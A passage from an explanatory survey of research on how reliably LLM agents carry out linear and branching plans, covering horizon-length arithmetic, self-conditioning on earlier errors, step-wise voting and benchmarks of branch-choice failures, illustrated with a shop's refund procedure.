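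Newer models also got worse at following the steps, even when they usually chose correctly. In the whole-task test, GPT-5.5's selection score fell only from 100 to 96, but its score for following the key steps fell from 80.0 to 71.8. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) similarly found that an agent can select the right skill and still fail the task, and that a related but wrong skill sometimes helps.

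Irrelevant plans seem to be less of a problem if they are easy to recognize. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) trained a model to decide when a skill was worth using, then added unrelated skills to its list of 18. The model almost never used them, and its success rate was 24.2% with 18 skills, 25.4% with 38 and 21.4% with 68. *EconSkills* (2026), a study of agents that look up economic data on the web, had less encouraging results when it put all 50 procedures in the prompt. It attributes this to plausible but inapplicable procedures competing for the model's attention, although the experiment didn't separate this from the effect of a longer prompt.

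*Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) considers it workable to let the agent pick skills from a small, carefully chosen collection, provided someone records which ones it loads. Once there are around a hundred skills, it recommends a separate selection step before the agent starts work. Models can also fail to act on a correct choice. In one run, GLM-5 planned to load three relevant skills, opened only the first and failed the task.

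### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the three-way comparison with models from 2026. The closest is a small test of network procedures by Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Machines*. Their agent had to assign an internet address to a device, such as a phone. It checked that the device was authorized and then whether it already had a permanent address. If it did, the agent registered that address; otherwise, the agent had to request a new one before registering it.

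In one version, the agent's prompt contained a set of procedures with these conditions. In another, the request listed the exact calls to make. Each of four Qwen models ran each version 50 times. The three more capable models had consistently high success rates, and the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, did poorly. This fits the earlier finding that conditions need not reduce a capable model's success rate much. However, the correct run had only three calls. Every run also used the same device, which had a permanent address, so a model that always assumed a permanent address would have looked as good as one that checked.

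Recent models can also follow longer branching plans. Dennis and colleagues put complete flowcharts in the prompt of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and had it talk to simulated customers. It failed in 11.5% of 200 conversations about travel bookings, 0.5% of those about technical support and 5% of those about insurance claims. The insurance flowchart had 55 nodes and the other two had 14 each, so the failure rate didn't simply rise with the size of the plan. But the study had no linear version for comparison, and the model that judged the conversations scored whether the agent followed the procedure through to an end point, which an agent could reach even after taking a wrong branch.

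Comparing different procedures is a poor substitute for testing the same one with and without branches. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested four open models on business procedures, some sequential and some branching. On two of the branching ones, the most common sequence of calls accounted for only 21% to 37% of the runs that followed the procedure. Different cases are supposed to take different paths through a branching procedure, so this variation isn't a sign of unreliability, as it might be with a linear plan. The researchers also had to work out which tools a branching case required before they could score it, and they left one procedure out of the scoring because it branched too widely.

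*What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) deliberately varied branching in a pilot with GPT-6 Luna. The success rate was 50 percentage points higher with more branching, but the pilot had only 16 runs, so the difference was four successes between two groups of eight. The pilot also varied three other features of the tasks at the same time. The paper warns against drawing any conclusions from the result.

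Current models can still fail when the decision at a branch is difficult, as the industrial data analyses in *DMAIC-Bench* showed. Those decisions required judging whether an analysis was sound, whereas the shop's decision only requires comparing two dates. A repeat of the routine experiment would need to include conditions of varying difficulty. It would also need to score branch choices separately, because with the original mix of calls a current model could score above 95% while guessing at most of its branches.

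## How long a sequence of steps an agent can carry out

Even a plan with no branches gets harder to complete as it gets longer. The formula for whole-run success, pⁿ, also gives the longest plan that an agent will probably finish. But models can fall well short of that length because their per-step accuracy declines during the run.

### The horizon formula

Suppose a company wants a plan to succeed with probability s. With accuracy p per step, the plan reaches its maximum length, H steps, when p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln p = ln s, and therefore:

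H = ln s / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calls H the horizon length and usually sets s at 50%. The table shows the longest plan, in whole steps, for each of three targets.

| Accuracy per step | 50% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 98% | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| 99% | 68 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 105 | 10 |
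| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,053 | 100 |

Raising accuracy from 90% to 91% extends the 50% horizon only from 6 steps to 7, while raising it from 98% to 99% doubles the horizon from 34 to 68. When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% makes plans ten times as long feasible, though it adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps. The last column applies to a shop that can tolerate an error in only one refund out of a hundred. Even at 99.9% accuracy per step, its plan can have no more than 10 steps.

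Small differences in how reliably current models complete each part of a task also grow over longer tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divided command-line tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, those rates fell to 47% and 16%.

The formula assumes that steps are independent, that accuracy stays constant, and that the agent never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues found in tests that accuracy does not stay constant.

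### A test with the plan supplied

To isolate mistakes in execution, Sinha and colleagues supplied both the plan and the facts needed to carry it out, so the model had nothing to decide. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the user named one or more words, which served as the plan, and the model added their values to a running total and reported it. In the example from the prompt, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the first total is 57. The next words, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring it to −39.

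In the first experiment, the user named one word per turn, and seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of different sizes had to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

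The researchers also scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right value to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early error didn't make all the later turns count as wrong. Accuracy still fell over successive turns. The models remained almost perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers, so the individual operations didn't explain the decline. Accuracy fell slowly when the models kept a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look up each number. A refund agent similarly has to look things up while keeping track of the order and the amount.

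### Mistakes in the history

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer, or because the models' earlier mistakes affected their later answers. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's past answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy on turn 100.

With a completely correct history, the smaller models still did worse on turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect under the same conditions. But they also did worse when the history contained errors, and more errors made them worse still. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue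 with another wrong sum. The same tendency helps when a prompt contains correct examples.

An early mistake in a long plan can make later steps go wrong too. Repeating the plan during the run may remind the agent of the steps, but it leaves earlier mistakes in the history.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer, fared much better. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. These models get extra training that rewards correct answers rather than likely text, and the software removes their earlier thinking from the history, so they work out each turn afresh. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

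Thinking may not fully solve the problem, however. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models wrong draft solutions to a number puzzle. When the models recognized that the draft was wrong, GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, still did much worse than it did without a draft, while models in the Nemotron family partly recovered and sometimes even did better. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), which tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions, more than 75% of the wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the context.

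It is harder to tell how much self-conditioning matters in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning because the agents repeated earlier mistakes. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know how to do the task.

The researchers tried two simple remedies. Telling models to recheck their previous total on every turn had mixed results. Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and Qwen3 models with thinking made new arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting old turns worked better, and the fewer turns the model could see, the longer it lasted. This is safe for a running sum, because the latest total contains everything the model needs. It is riskier when mistakes have consequences outside the conversation. *Cleaning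 an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that mistakes never had such consequences in the self-conditioning experiments. If the shop's agent has refunded $45 instead of $36, deleting that call from the history doesn't bring the money back and may lead the agent to issue another refund.

### How many steps fit in one answer

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues named many words at once and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, none of the models managed more than six words, including the large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Reasoning models got much further:

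| Model (all from 2025) | Steps in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Converting these lengths to accuracy per step with the horizon formula makes the differences look much smaller. An 80% success rate over 2,176 steps corresponds to 99.99% accuracy per step, and the same rate over 120 steps corresponds to 99.8%. GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini's, but the gap in accuracy per step was less than 0.2 percentage points.

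The scores are rough because each of these models had only 20 to 50 runs. In theory, a model could also add up a list in parallel instead of one word at a time, so the researchers repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is harder to do in parallel. The results were similar. Models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written working, but they managed many more with thinking.

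### Handing a model the algorithm

Three months earlier, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion from puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a temporary stop. The player can move only one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for 3 disks and 1,023 for 10. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small puzzles reliably, but their success rate began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

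The researchers then put the solving algorithm in the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less work than discovering one, but performance still collapsed at about the same point. They concluded that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding solutions.

A constant error rate per move can look like a collapse as puzzles get longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. A model that solved 80% of puzzles with six disks would solve 64% with seven, 41% with eight, 17% with nine and 3% with ten, even if it was equally accurate on every move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It gave models an explicit rule for every move and found the same collapse, with a curve that fits an accumulation of small random errors. But a constant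 error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, yet got past move 100 with 10.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that Apple's test counted models as failing to solve a puzzle when they had declined to type out a long answer. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so an output limit of 64,000 tokens only fits the moves for 12 or 13 disks, and one model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, although there were few trials.

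The output limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the full list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and attributes it to models cutting their lists short. But in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Shortened lists probably account for some of the failures, especially on the largest puzzles, and wrong moves for many of the others. Lawsen's programs suggest that the models had learned the method, which fits Sinha and colleagues' view that they failed at carrying it out.

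The Apple result is also weaker evidence about ordinary numbered plans than it may seem. The Hanoi algorithm was a recursive program, which repeatedly calls itself on smaller versions of the puzzle, so a model had to work out the individual moves while keeping track of all the unfinished calls. In the second puzzle the researchers tried, Checkers Jumping, the supplied algorithm was a search that tries moves and backs up from dead ends. The model still had to find the solution, so this barely tested whether it could follow prescribed steps.

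### One step per call, with a vote

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. A program called the model separately for each move, with a prompt containing the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned the next move and the new position, and the program included both in the next prompt.

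The strategy was much easier to apply than Apple's recursive program. The model alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg and making the only legal move with another disk. No call includes the long history or record of past mistakes that Sinha and colleagues identified as causes of decline, and the error rate per step stayed about the same as the researchers added disks.

Separate calls aren't enough by themselves, because a model with 99.9% accuracy is practically certain to go wrong somewhere in a million steps. For each move, the program therefore collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong answers are identical. The right answer then wins with probability:

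p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Raising this per-step success rate to the power n gives the success rate for a plan of n steps. If the model is 99.9% accurate on each step, a required lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing the million moves without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. On a 20-step plan with 98% accuracy per step, a lead of two raises the success rate from 67% to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the plan's length, but a lead of k takes at least k calls per step. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

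The program also threw out answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Voting only works if wrong answers rarely match, and filtering made it less common for two answers to contain the same mistake. Even so, one move took 18 votes to settle because the model repeatedly treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one.

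Voting lowers accuracy when a particular wrong answer is more common than the right one. This may explain why voting barely helped when Sinha and colleagues tried it on Gemma3-12B. With two words per turn and no written working, the model was usually wrong, so its most common answer was usually wrong too.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found the same weakness in one-step calls. It used Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of n checkers swap places along a row in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt gave a rule for choosing each move, which Apple's search algorithm did not. With voting, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting solved the puzzle in every run with 14 checkers on each side, in none with 15, and in 96% with 16. With 15, the model was wrong more than half the time in a few positions, typically because it added an extra checker to a long row of identical ones. Length can't explain the failures,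 since the puzzle takes more moves with 16 checkers on each side than with 15.

Pushkin and Abbé got the model past these positions by giving it slightly more context. When the answers for a move disagreed, the program had the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and took its votes from those predictions. This raised GPT-5.2's success rate with 15 checkers from zero to 100%. It raised o4-mini's rate with 13 checkers from zero to 76%, but used almost five times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

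The shop could run its linear refund plan in the same way, with a program passing the order number and the price from one call to the next. The program would have to hold the vote before running the refund tool, so that the refund is issued only once. Voting would catch an occasional typing error in the amount, but not an instruction that the model misreads every time. The shop would also have to decide what information the program passes on. In the Tower of Hanoi, only the position of the disks matters, but a customer's first message may include a detail that becomes important only at the last step.

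### Measurements from 2026

Newer models also have more trouble with long tasks than with short ones, but most recent tests leave the planning to the agent, so they don't isolate execution. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the best model, Grok 4.5, earned at least 95% of the available credit on 28% of the 46 tasks, and most models had no perfect scores. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for 3D simulations, GPT-6 Astra's score on simulations with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short ones, although its score fell less when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex software.

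In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models two numbers and a complete list of arithmetic steps, each using results from earlier ones. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Some of the decline came from multiplication and division, which can produce very large numbers, but accuracy still fell from 60% to 34% when every value stayed below 100.

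These averages combine very different models, from one with 1.5 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, and include none of the leading commercial models, so they can't be used to predict how many steps a particular model can carry out. If every model had the same constant accuracy per step, a 63% success rate at 5 steps would imply about 0.02% at 95 steps, far below the 20% that the researchers measured.

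In the ten models that usually showed their work, arithmetic slips were the most common first error. But mistakes in keeping track, such as using the wrong earlier result or skipping a step, grew from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors as the procedures got longer. Average accuracy was about 24 percentage points lower when a step could use results from up to seven steps back than when it depended on the step just before it. A plan that restates an earlier result where the agent needs it might prevent some of these errors, though Panda and colleagues didn't test that.

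## How agents choose the wrong branch

An agent that loses its place in a linear plan skips a step or repeats one. In a branching plan, it can also carry out every step perfectly on a path meant for a different case. The refund plan alone leaves room for several such errors:

- The agent misjudges a condition. The customer writes that the item is "as good as new", and the agent takes this to mean that the package is sealed.
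- It judges the condition correctly but does the wrong thing. It notes that the package is open, then refunds the full price.
- It skips the test. The order is recent, so it refunds the full price without asking about the seal.
- It follows a general rule when an exception applies. If the shop added a line saying that clearance items are never refundable, the agent might still refund one because it arrived within 30 days.
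- It loses its place after a jump. The customer corrects the order number and the agent looks up the new order, but then it checks the delivery date of the old one.

### Testing a condition and acting on it

At least in small models with simple rules, judging a condition and acting on it are separate internal stages. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three open models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise cat". A model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers copied its internal state at one layer from one run into another to see whether the answer changed.

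Suppose the number is 7, so the answer is "dog". When the researchers copied in a middle layer from a run with the number 3, the answer almost always changed to "cat". When they copied the same layer from a run with the number 7 but the rule reversed, the answer almost always stayed "dog", although that run's own answer was "cat". The middle layer therefore held whether the condition was true, and the model turned this into a word only in later layers. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, this shift came between layers 22 and 23. The pattern met the researchers' criterion in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language. However, the models got at least 93% of these easy questions right, so the experiment doesn't show which stage fails when a condition is hard.

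Zou and colleagues examined failures at the judging stage, in which a model matched a user's reply to the wrong arrow of a flowchart. Even a strong model had trouble with ambiguous replies, and superficial wording misled it in yes-or-no decisions. For example, if the shop's agent asks whether the package is still sealed, "I haven't used it" sounds like a yes, but the customer may have opened the package without using the product.

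### Wide and deep procedures

Real procedures can have far more branches than the refund plan. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 23 procedures that departments at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, were already giving to language models. Each of its 397 tasks contains a goal, a procedure, an input such as a customer conversation, and a required output format. The specifications average 5,040 tokens. The model receives everything at once and answers once, without calling tools or talking to a live customer.

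Thirteen of the procedures are wide. They have at most three levels, but a single decision can have more than 10 options, and the average procedure has about 58 end points. The other ten are deep, with long chains of conditions that the model must follow in order.

A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2, and an answer in the wrong format earns nothing. Wang and colleagues multiply the average by 100, so a model that is always wrong but always uses the right format scores 20. If all the answers have the right format, a model's score S and its share of correct answers c are related by:

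S = 100c + 20(1 − c), and therefore c = (S − 20) / 80

The table applies this formula to six of the 18 model versions in the test.

| Model | Deep: score | Deep: correct | Wide: score | Wide: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 64 | 55% | 32 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 60 | 50% | 32 | 15% |
| o3-mini (high) | 54 | 43% | 29 | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51 | 39% | 26 | 8% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 51 | 39% | 23 | 4% |
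| DeepSeek-V3.1, no thinking | 50 | 38% | 24 | 5% |

The true shares are slightly higher for models that broke the format. Claude Opus 4 broke it in 39 of the 397 tasks, which raises its shares by about two and a half percentage points on average.

Wang and colleagues' counts for the top model, DeepSeek-V3.1, contain an error. The paper lists 132 correct answers, 268 wrong ones in the right format and 7 in the wrong format, which makes 407 answers to 397 tasks. The counts for the next two models, Claude Opus 4 and Doubao-Seed-1.6, add up correctly. Most likely, 268 should be 258, which would correct the total and give an average of 46 per task, the same as the model's overall score. DeepSeek-V3.1 would then have 132 correct answers to Claude's 131, a lead too small to be meaningful.

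Scores also varied greatly within each group. DeepSeek-V3.1 got about 95% of the tasks right for one deep procedure, customer service for food deliveries, but only 10% for another, checking whether a hotel had rooms. On four of the 13 wide procedures it scored 19 or 20, meaning it got almost nothing right. Each procedure had 17 tasks on average, so the scores for single procedures are rough.

### Route blindness

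Wang and colleagues use the term "route blindness" for taking a wrong branch or jumping to a step that doesn't come next. In the deep procedures, models often skipped intermediate steps. The reasoning models' written thinking shows that they did this because they treated the conversation as already meeting the requirements for a later step when it didn't. An agent would make the same mistake if it took "it arrived last week and I don't want it" as enough information for a full refund.

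In both kinds of procedure, models also favoured general rules over specific ones. One instruction gave step 9 priority if a query involved both step 3 and step 9, but models often chose step 3. In deep procedures, models without thinking also sometimes added an unrelated step to an otherwise sensible answer, or listed several possible steps instead of choosing one.

The researchers found route blindness in about two-thirds of the three best models' wrong answers, but many of those answers had more than one fault. Of Claude Opus 4's 227 wrong answers in the right format, 151 showed route blindness, 149 a misunderstanding of the conversation, and 60 a calculation error. If every wrong answer had at least one of these faults, route blindness was the only fault in between 18 and 78 of them, or about a third at most.

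A model can understand the procedure and still choose the wrong branch because it misreads a hard-to-follow conversation. In one conversation, a customer threatens to file a complaint but ends with "I'll let it slide this time", and models still treated the complaint as active. In another, a driver's navigation system talks over a phone call, and models missed the driver's "yes" among the directions.

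To find out what made the routes themselves difficult, the researchers simplified one task in stages. The task was to follow a procedure for clarifying bulk orders, which involved no confusing conversation or arithmetic. Scores rose sharply when the researchers asked about a single rule but left the full procedure in the prompt. Removing the rest of the procedure then made little difference. In this case, at least, the models could find and apply one rule in a long text but had trouble applying many together.

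Simplifying a task that depended on detecting sarcasm helped much less, and accuracy levelled off at around 70%. In a third experiment, models had to work out how long a customer-service agent took to reply. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 40% on the full task to 90% on a direct question. The 40% is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the same model scored 20 on this procedure, which means it got almost nothing right. The experiment probably used a more lenient standard.

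### Are many options harder than a long chain?

The gap between 55% and 15% may overstate how much harder wide procedures are than deep ones, because the two groups contain different kinds of work. The deep procedures mostly involve deciding what to say next to a customer, while the wide ones include extracting facts from a conversation, classifying names and rating emotions. Both procedures that Wang and colleagues use to illustrate arithmetic errors are wide.

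The scoring may also widen the gap, since one wrong detail makes the whole answer wrong. A later version of *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides its 397 tasks into 3,422 subtasks, or almost nine per task. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each of nine details right would get all nine right only 13% of the time. If the wide tasks ask for more details, models would score lower on them even if each choice were no harder.

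The test is also harder than ordinary work. The researchers chose inputs that the company's staff had found difficult, and deliberately left some gaps in the procedures' logic, though they removed outright contradictions. The scores are therefore more useful for studying how models fail than for predicting how often they will fail in ordinary work.

*Video-IFBench* (2026) tested the effect of the number of options more directly, by adding wrong branches while keeping the correct one the same. Models had to watch a video and follow the instruction whose condition fit it. Going from two branches to four lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 66.7% to 56.5%, and that of Qwen3.5-397B, run without thinking, from 58.0% to 39.1%. This suggests that more options make the choice harder, though Gemini's 10-point drop is far smaller than the gap in *SOP-Maze*.

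Qwen3.5-397B also scored lower when the correct branch came third than when it came first. Its score fell from 70.6% to 29.4% without thinking, and from 76.5% to 52.9% with thinking. All four figures are multiples of one-seventeenth, so there may have been only 17 cases for each position, and the true effect could be quite a bit smaller or larger. If the pattern holds for text, an agent choosing among ten kinds of complaint would be more likely to miss the ones near the end of the list.

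### Deeper nesting

Nested conditions make a procedure harder in a different way, because one wrong turn near the start prevents the agent from reaching the right end point. In *Video-IFBench*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.6% on instructions with two to four levels of nesting and 55.6% on those with eight to 14. Qwen3.5-397B with thinking fell from 40.5% to 22.2%. Deeply nested instructions are usually longer too, which could explain part of the drop.

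*If, Then, Otherwise* (2026) tested agents that navigate by following written directions. It varied how deeply the conditions were nested and, separately, how many conditional directions came in a row. The agents chose the right branch less often as either increased, and their overall success rate fell even more than their accuracy at choosing branches.

Models can make mistakes on nested instructions even when they have no branch to choose. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tested seven leading models by asking for documents with requirements inside requirements, such as a word that had to appear in one subsection of one section. The best model met all the requirements in barely more than half of the 600 prompts, and accuracy fell sharply as the nesting went from zero to three levels. The scoring is strict, though, because if a section is missing, everything that belongs inside it counts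 as wrong.

### Instructions made from code

People may disagree about which branch of a business procedure is right. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LogicIF*, avoided this by making their instructions from computer code. They collected 426 functions that solve difficult programming-contest problems, and had OpenAI's o4-mini make them more complex and describe each one step by step in ordinary English. The average description has 662 words, and the average function has about five conditions and five loops. Experts who checked the descriptions judged that 97% matched the code fully and correctly.

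The models had to carry out the instructions on given inputs by writing text, without seeing or writing code. The researchers ran the functions to get the correct results. They also added counters to each function to record things like how many times a branch ran, and the models had to report these counts along with the answer. Each instruction had about seven test inputs, and a model got credit for the instruction only if the answer and all the counts were right for every input.

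To sort the instructions by difficulty, Zhang and colleagues calculated a score for each function:

difficulty = 3D + 2F + C + 0.5L

D is the deepest level of nesting, F is the number of calls to other functions, C is the number of decision points (such as conditions and loops), and L is the number of lines. One more level of nesting counts as much as three more decision points or six more lines.

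| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.9% | 89.7% | 74.1% | 85.0% |
| o3 | 89.4% | 84.8% | 72.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 81.7% | 75.9% | 51.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 58.6% | 39.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no thinking | 69.0% | 37.9% | 24.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 50.0% | 27.6% | 13.7% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 38.7% | 17.9% | 5.0% | 20.7% |
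| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 19.7% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 8.9% |

Scores for single inputs would be much higher. If the inputs were equally hard and errors were independent, GPT-5's 74.1% on hard instructions would correspond to about 96% per input, and GPT-4o's 5.0% to about 66%. The real per-input figures are probably somewhat lower, because some instructions are harder than others.

The hard instructions differ from the easy ones in length and function calls as well as branching, so conditions alone don't explain the decline. Loops also add work, because the model has to test any condition inside them on every round. The refund plan has only three conditions, and in most cases the agent tests each once. An agent's score on the easy instructions is therefore a better guide to how it would handle such a plan than its score on the hard ones, though even the easy instructions are more demanding than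 the refund plan.

Models rarely skipped steps or did them in the wrong order. GPT-4.1 sorted the failures by type, and each of these two errors usually accounted for less than 10% of a model's failures. More often, the model lost track of a value, misread the instructions, or carried out a condition or loop incorrectly. Mistakes with conditions, loops and similar structures made up 53.5% of the errors of Gemma-3-27B, a small open model. Claude 4 Sonnet lost track of a value in 38.8% of its errors. The categories overlap, because a model that uses the wrong value will also take the wrong branch.

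In one of the misordered cases, the model tested a condition at the wrong moment. The instructions introduced a loop that "keeps going until x becomes zero". In each round, the model had to process item x before checking whether to stop because x was zero. It stopped as soon as x reached zero, so it left out the last item and answered 21 instead of 24. The numbered steps were clear, but the introduction to the loop suggested the wrong reading. Many business procedures use "until" in the same loose way.

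### Right answers by the wrong path

Models often gave the right answer but the wrong counts. GPT-4.1 mini answered every input correctly on 71.2% of the hard instructions, but got both the answers and the counts right on only 41.7%. For GPT-5, the figures were 88.5% and 74.1%.

In one example, the instructions sort items into groups by having each item point to another item or to itself. To find an item's group, the model checks where it points. If it points to itself, the search ends. Otherwise, the model has to search again from the item it points to. Item 1 pointed to item 3, and the model gave 3 as the group without checking where item 3 pointed. Item 3 happened to point to itself, so the answer was right, but the model reported 12 searches instead of 13. The shortcut would have given a wrong answer if item 3 had pointed anywhere else.

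A model can follow the right path and still record a wrong count. In another example, the model made all seven calls that the instructions required and got the right answer, but it misnumbered the levels and recorded the deepest as 5 instead of 3. The gap between the two scores is therefore an upper limit on how often a model reached the right answer by a wrong path.

### Thinking and writing code

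Thinking before answering raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score on the full set from 43.9% to 69.7% and more than tripled Qwen3-32B's. Zhang and colleagues found that, when Claude followed an instruction correctly only with thinking, it had sometimes worked out the whole answer in its thinking and sometimes written a detailed plan first. In *SOP-Maze*, thinking also raised DeepSeek-V3.1's share of correct answers, from about 38% to 55% on deep procedures and from 5% to 15% on wide ones.

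*When Thinking Fails* tested more than 20 models on other kinds of instructions, about the form and content of an answer, and found that accuracy consistently fell when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. To follow those instructions, a model mostly has to remember requirements, while in *LogicIF* it has to work out intermediate results. A branching plan can involve both, for example if the shop wants the agent to compare two dates and never mention a competitor.

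Instead of working through the logic by hand, a real agent could often write a short program and run it, much as Lawsen had models do for the Tower of Hanoi. Zhang and colleagues ruled this out because they were testing whether models can follow instructions in ordinary language, and some instructions have no equivalent in code. Their example is to keep asking the user for clarification until the request is clear.

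The objection still applies to conditions about numbers, such as the refund plan's date test, because an agent that leaves them to a program doesn't need the skill that *LogicIF* measures. But a program can't easily decide whether "I opened it but never used it" means that the package is open. *LogicIF* doesn't test judgements of this kind, which caused many of the errors in *SOP-Maze*. The models in *LogicIF* also date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 already followed 85% of the instructions, so newer models can probably follow nearly all of them.

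### Jumping to a step that isn't next

After a branch, the next step is often elsewhere on the page, as when the refund plan goes from branch 3a to step 4. *RIFT* (Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026) tested jumps that didn't depend on a condition. Models received lists of 10 to 300 trivia questions from *Jeopardy!*, and an arrow after each question pointed to the one to answer next.

In the linear lists, the arrow pointed to the next question. In the jumping lists, it pointed a fixed number of places ahead and wrapped around at the end. With five questions and jumps of two places, the order is 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The researchers chose the jumps so the model would reach every question exactly once. They used the same questions in both versions and also asked each question separately as a baseline.

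The table shows average accuracy for the six models, all of them open models from 2025.

| Model | Single question | Linear list | Jumping list |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8% | 55.1% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 80.5% | 51.9% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, no thinking | 75.3% | 40.0% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3% | 17.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 67.1% | 34.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, no thinking | 55.7% | 27.2% | 1.8% |

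Jaffe and colleagues report a drop of "up to 72%". This is the difference in percentage points between single questions and jumping lists for the larger Qwen3 model without thinking. Almost half of that drop, 35 points, had already occurred in the linear list, and the jumps added another 38 points. The models with thinking did better than their counterparts without it, and the small Qwen3 model with thinking beat the larger one without it on the jumping lists. Even so, the best model got only about one answer in seven right.

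Much of the loss came from the way the test scored answers. The model had to output only its answers, separated by commas, and an evaluator compared them with the correct list position by position. If a model skipped one question early on, all its later answers were out of position and usually counted as wrong, so one slip could produce a hundred errors. Depending on the model, between 33% and 60% of the wrong answers were correct answers to a different question in the list, which shows that the model had lost its place.

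The output format also made it harder to keep track, because a list of bare answers doesn't show which question each one belongs to. To find the next arrow, a model without thinking had to work out from its last answer which question it had just done. A real agent has a better record because its history contains every tool call. The prompt also told the model "Never analyze the task or comment on it", which may have discouraged it from working out the order first.

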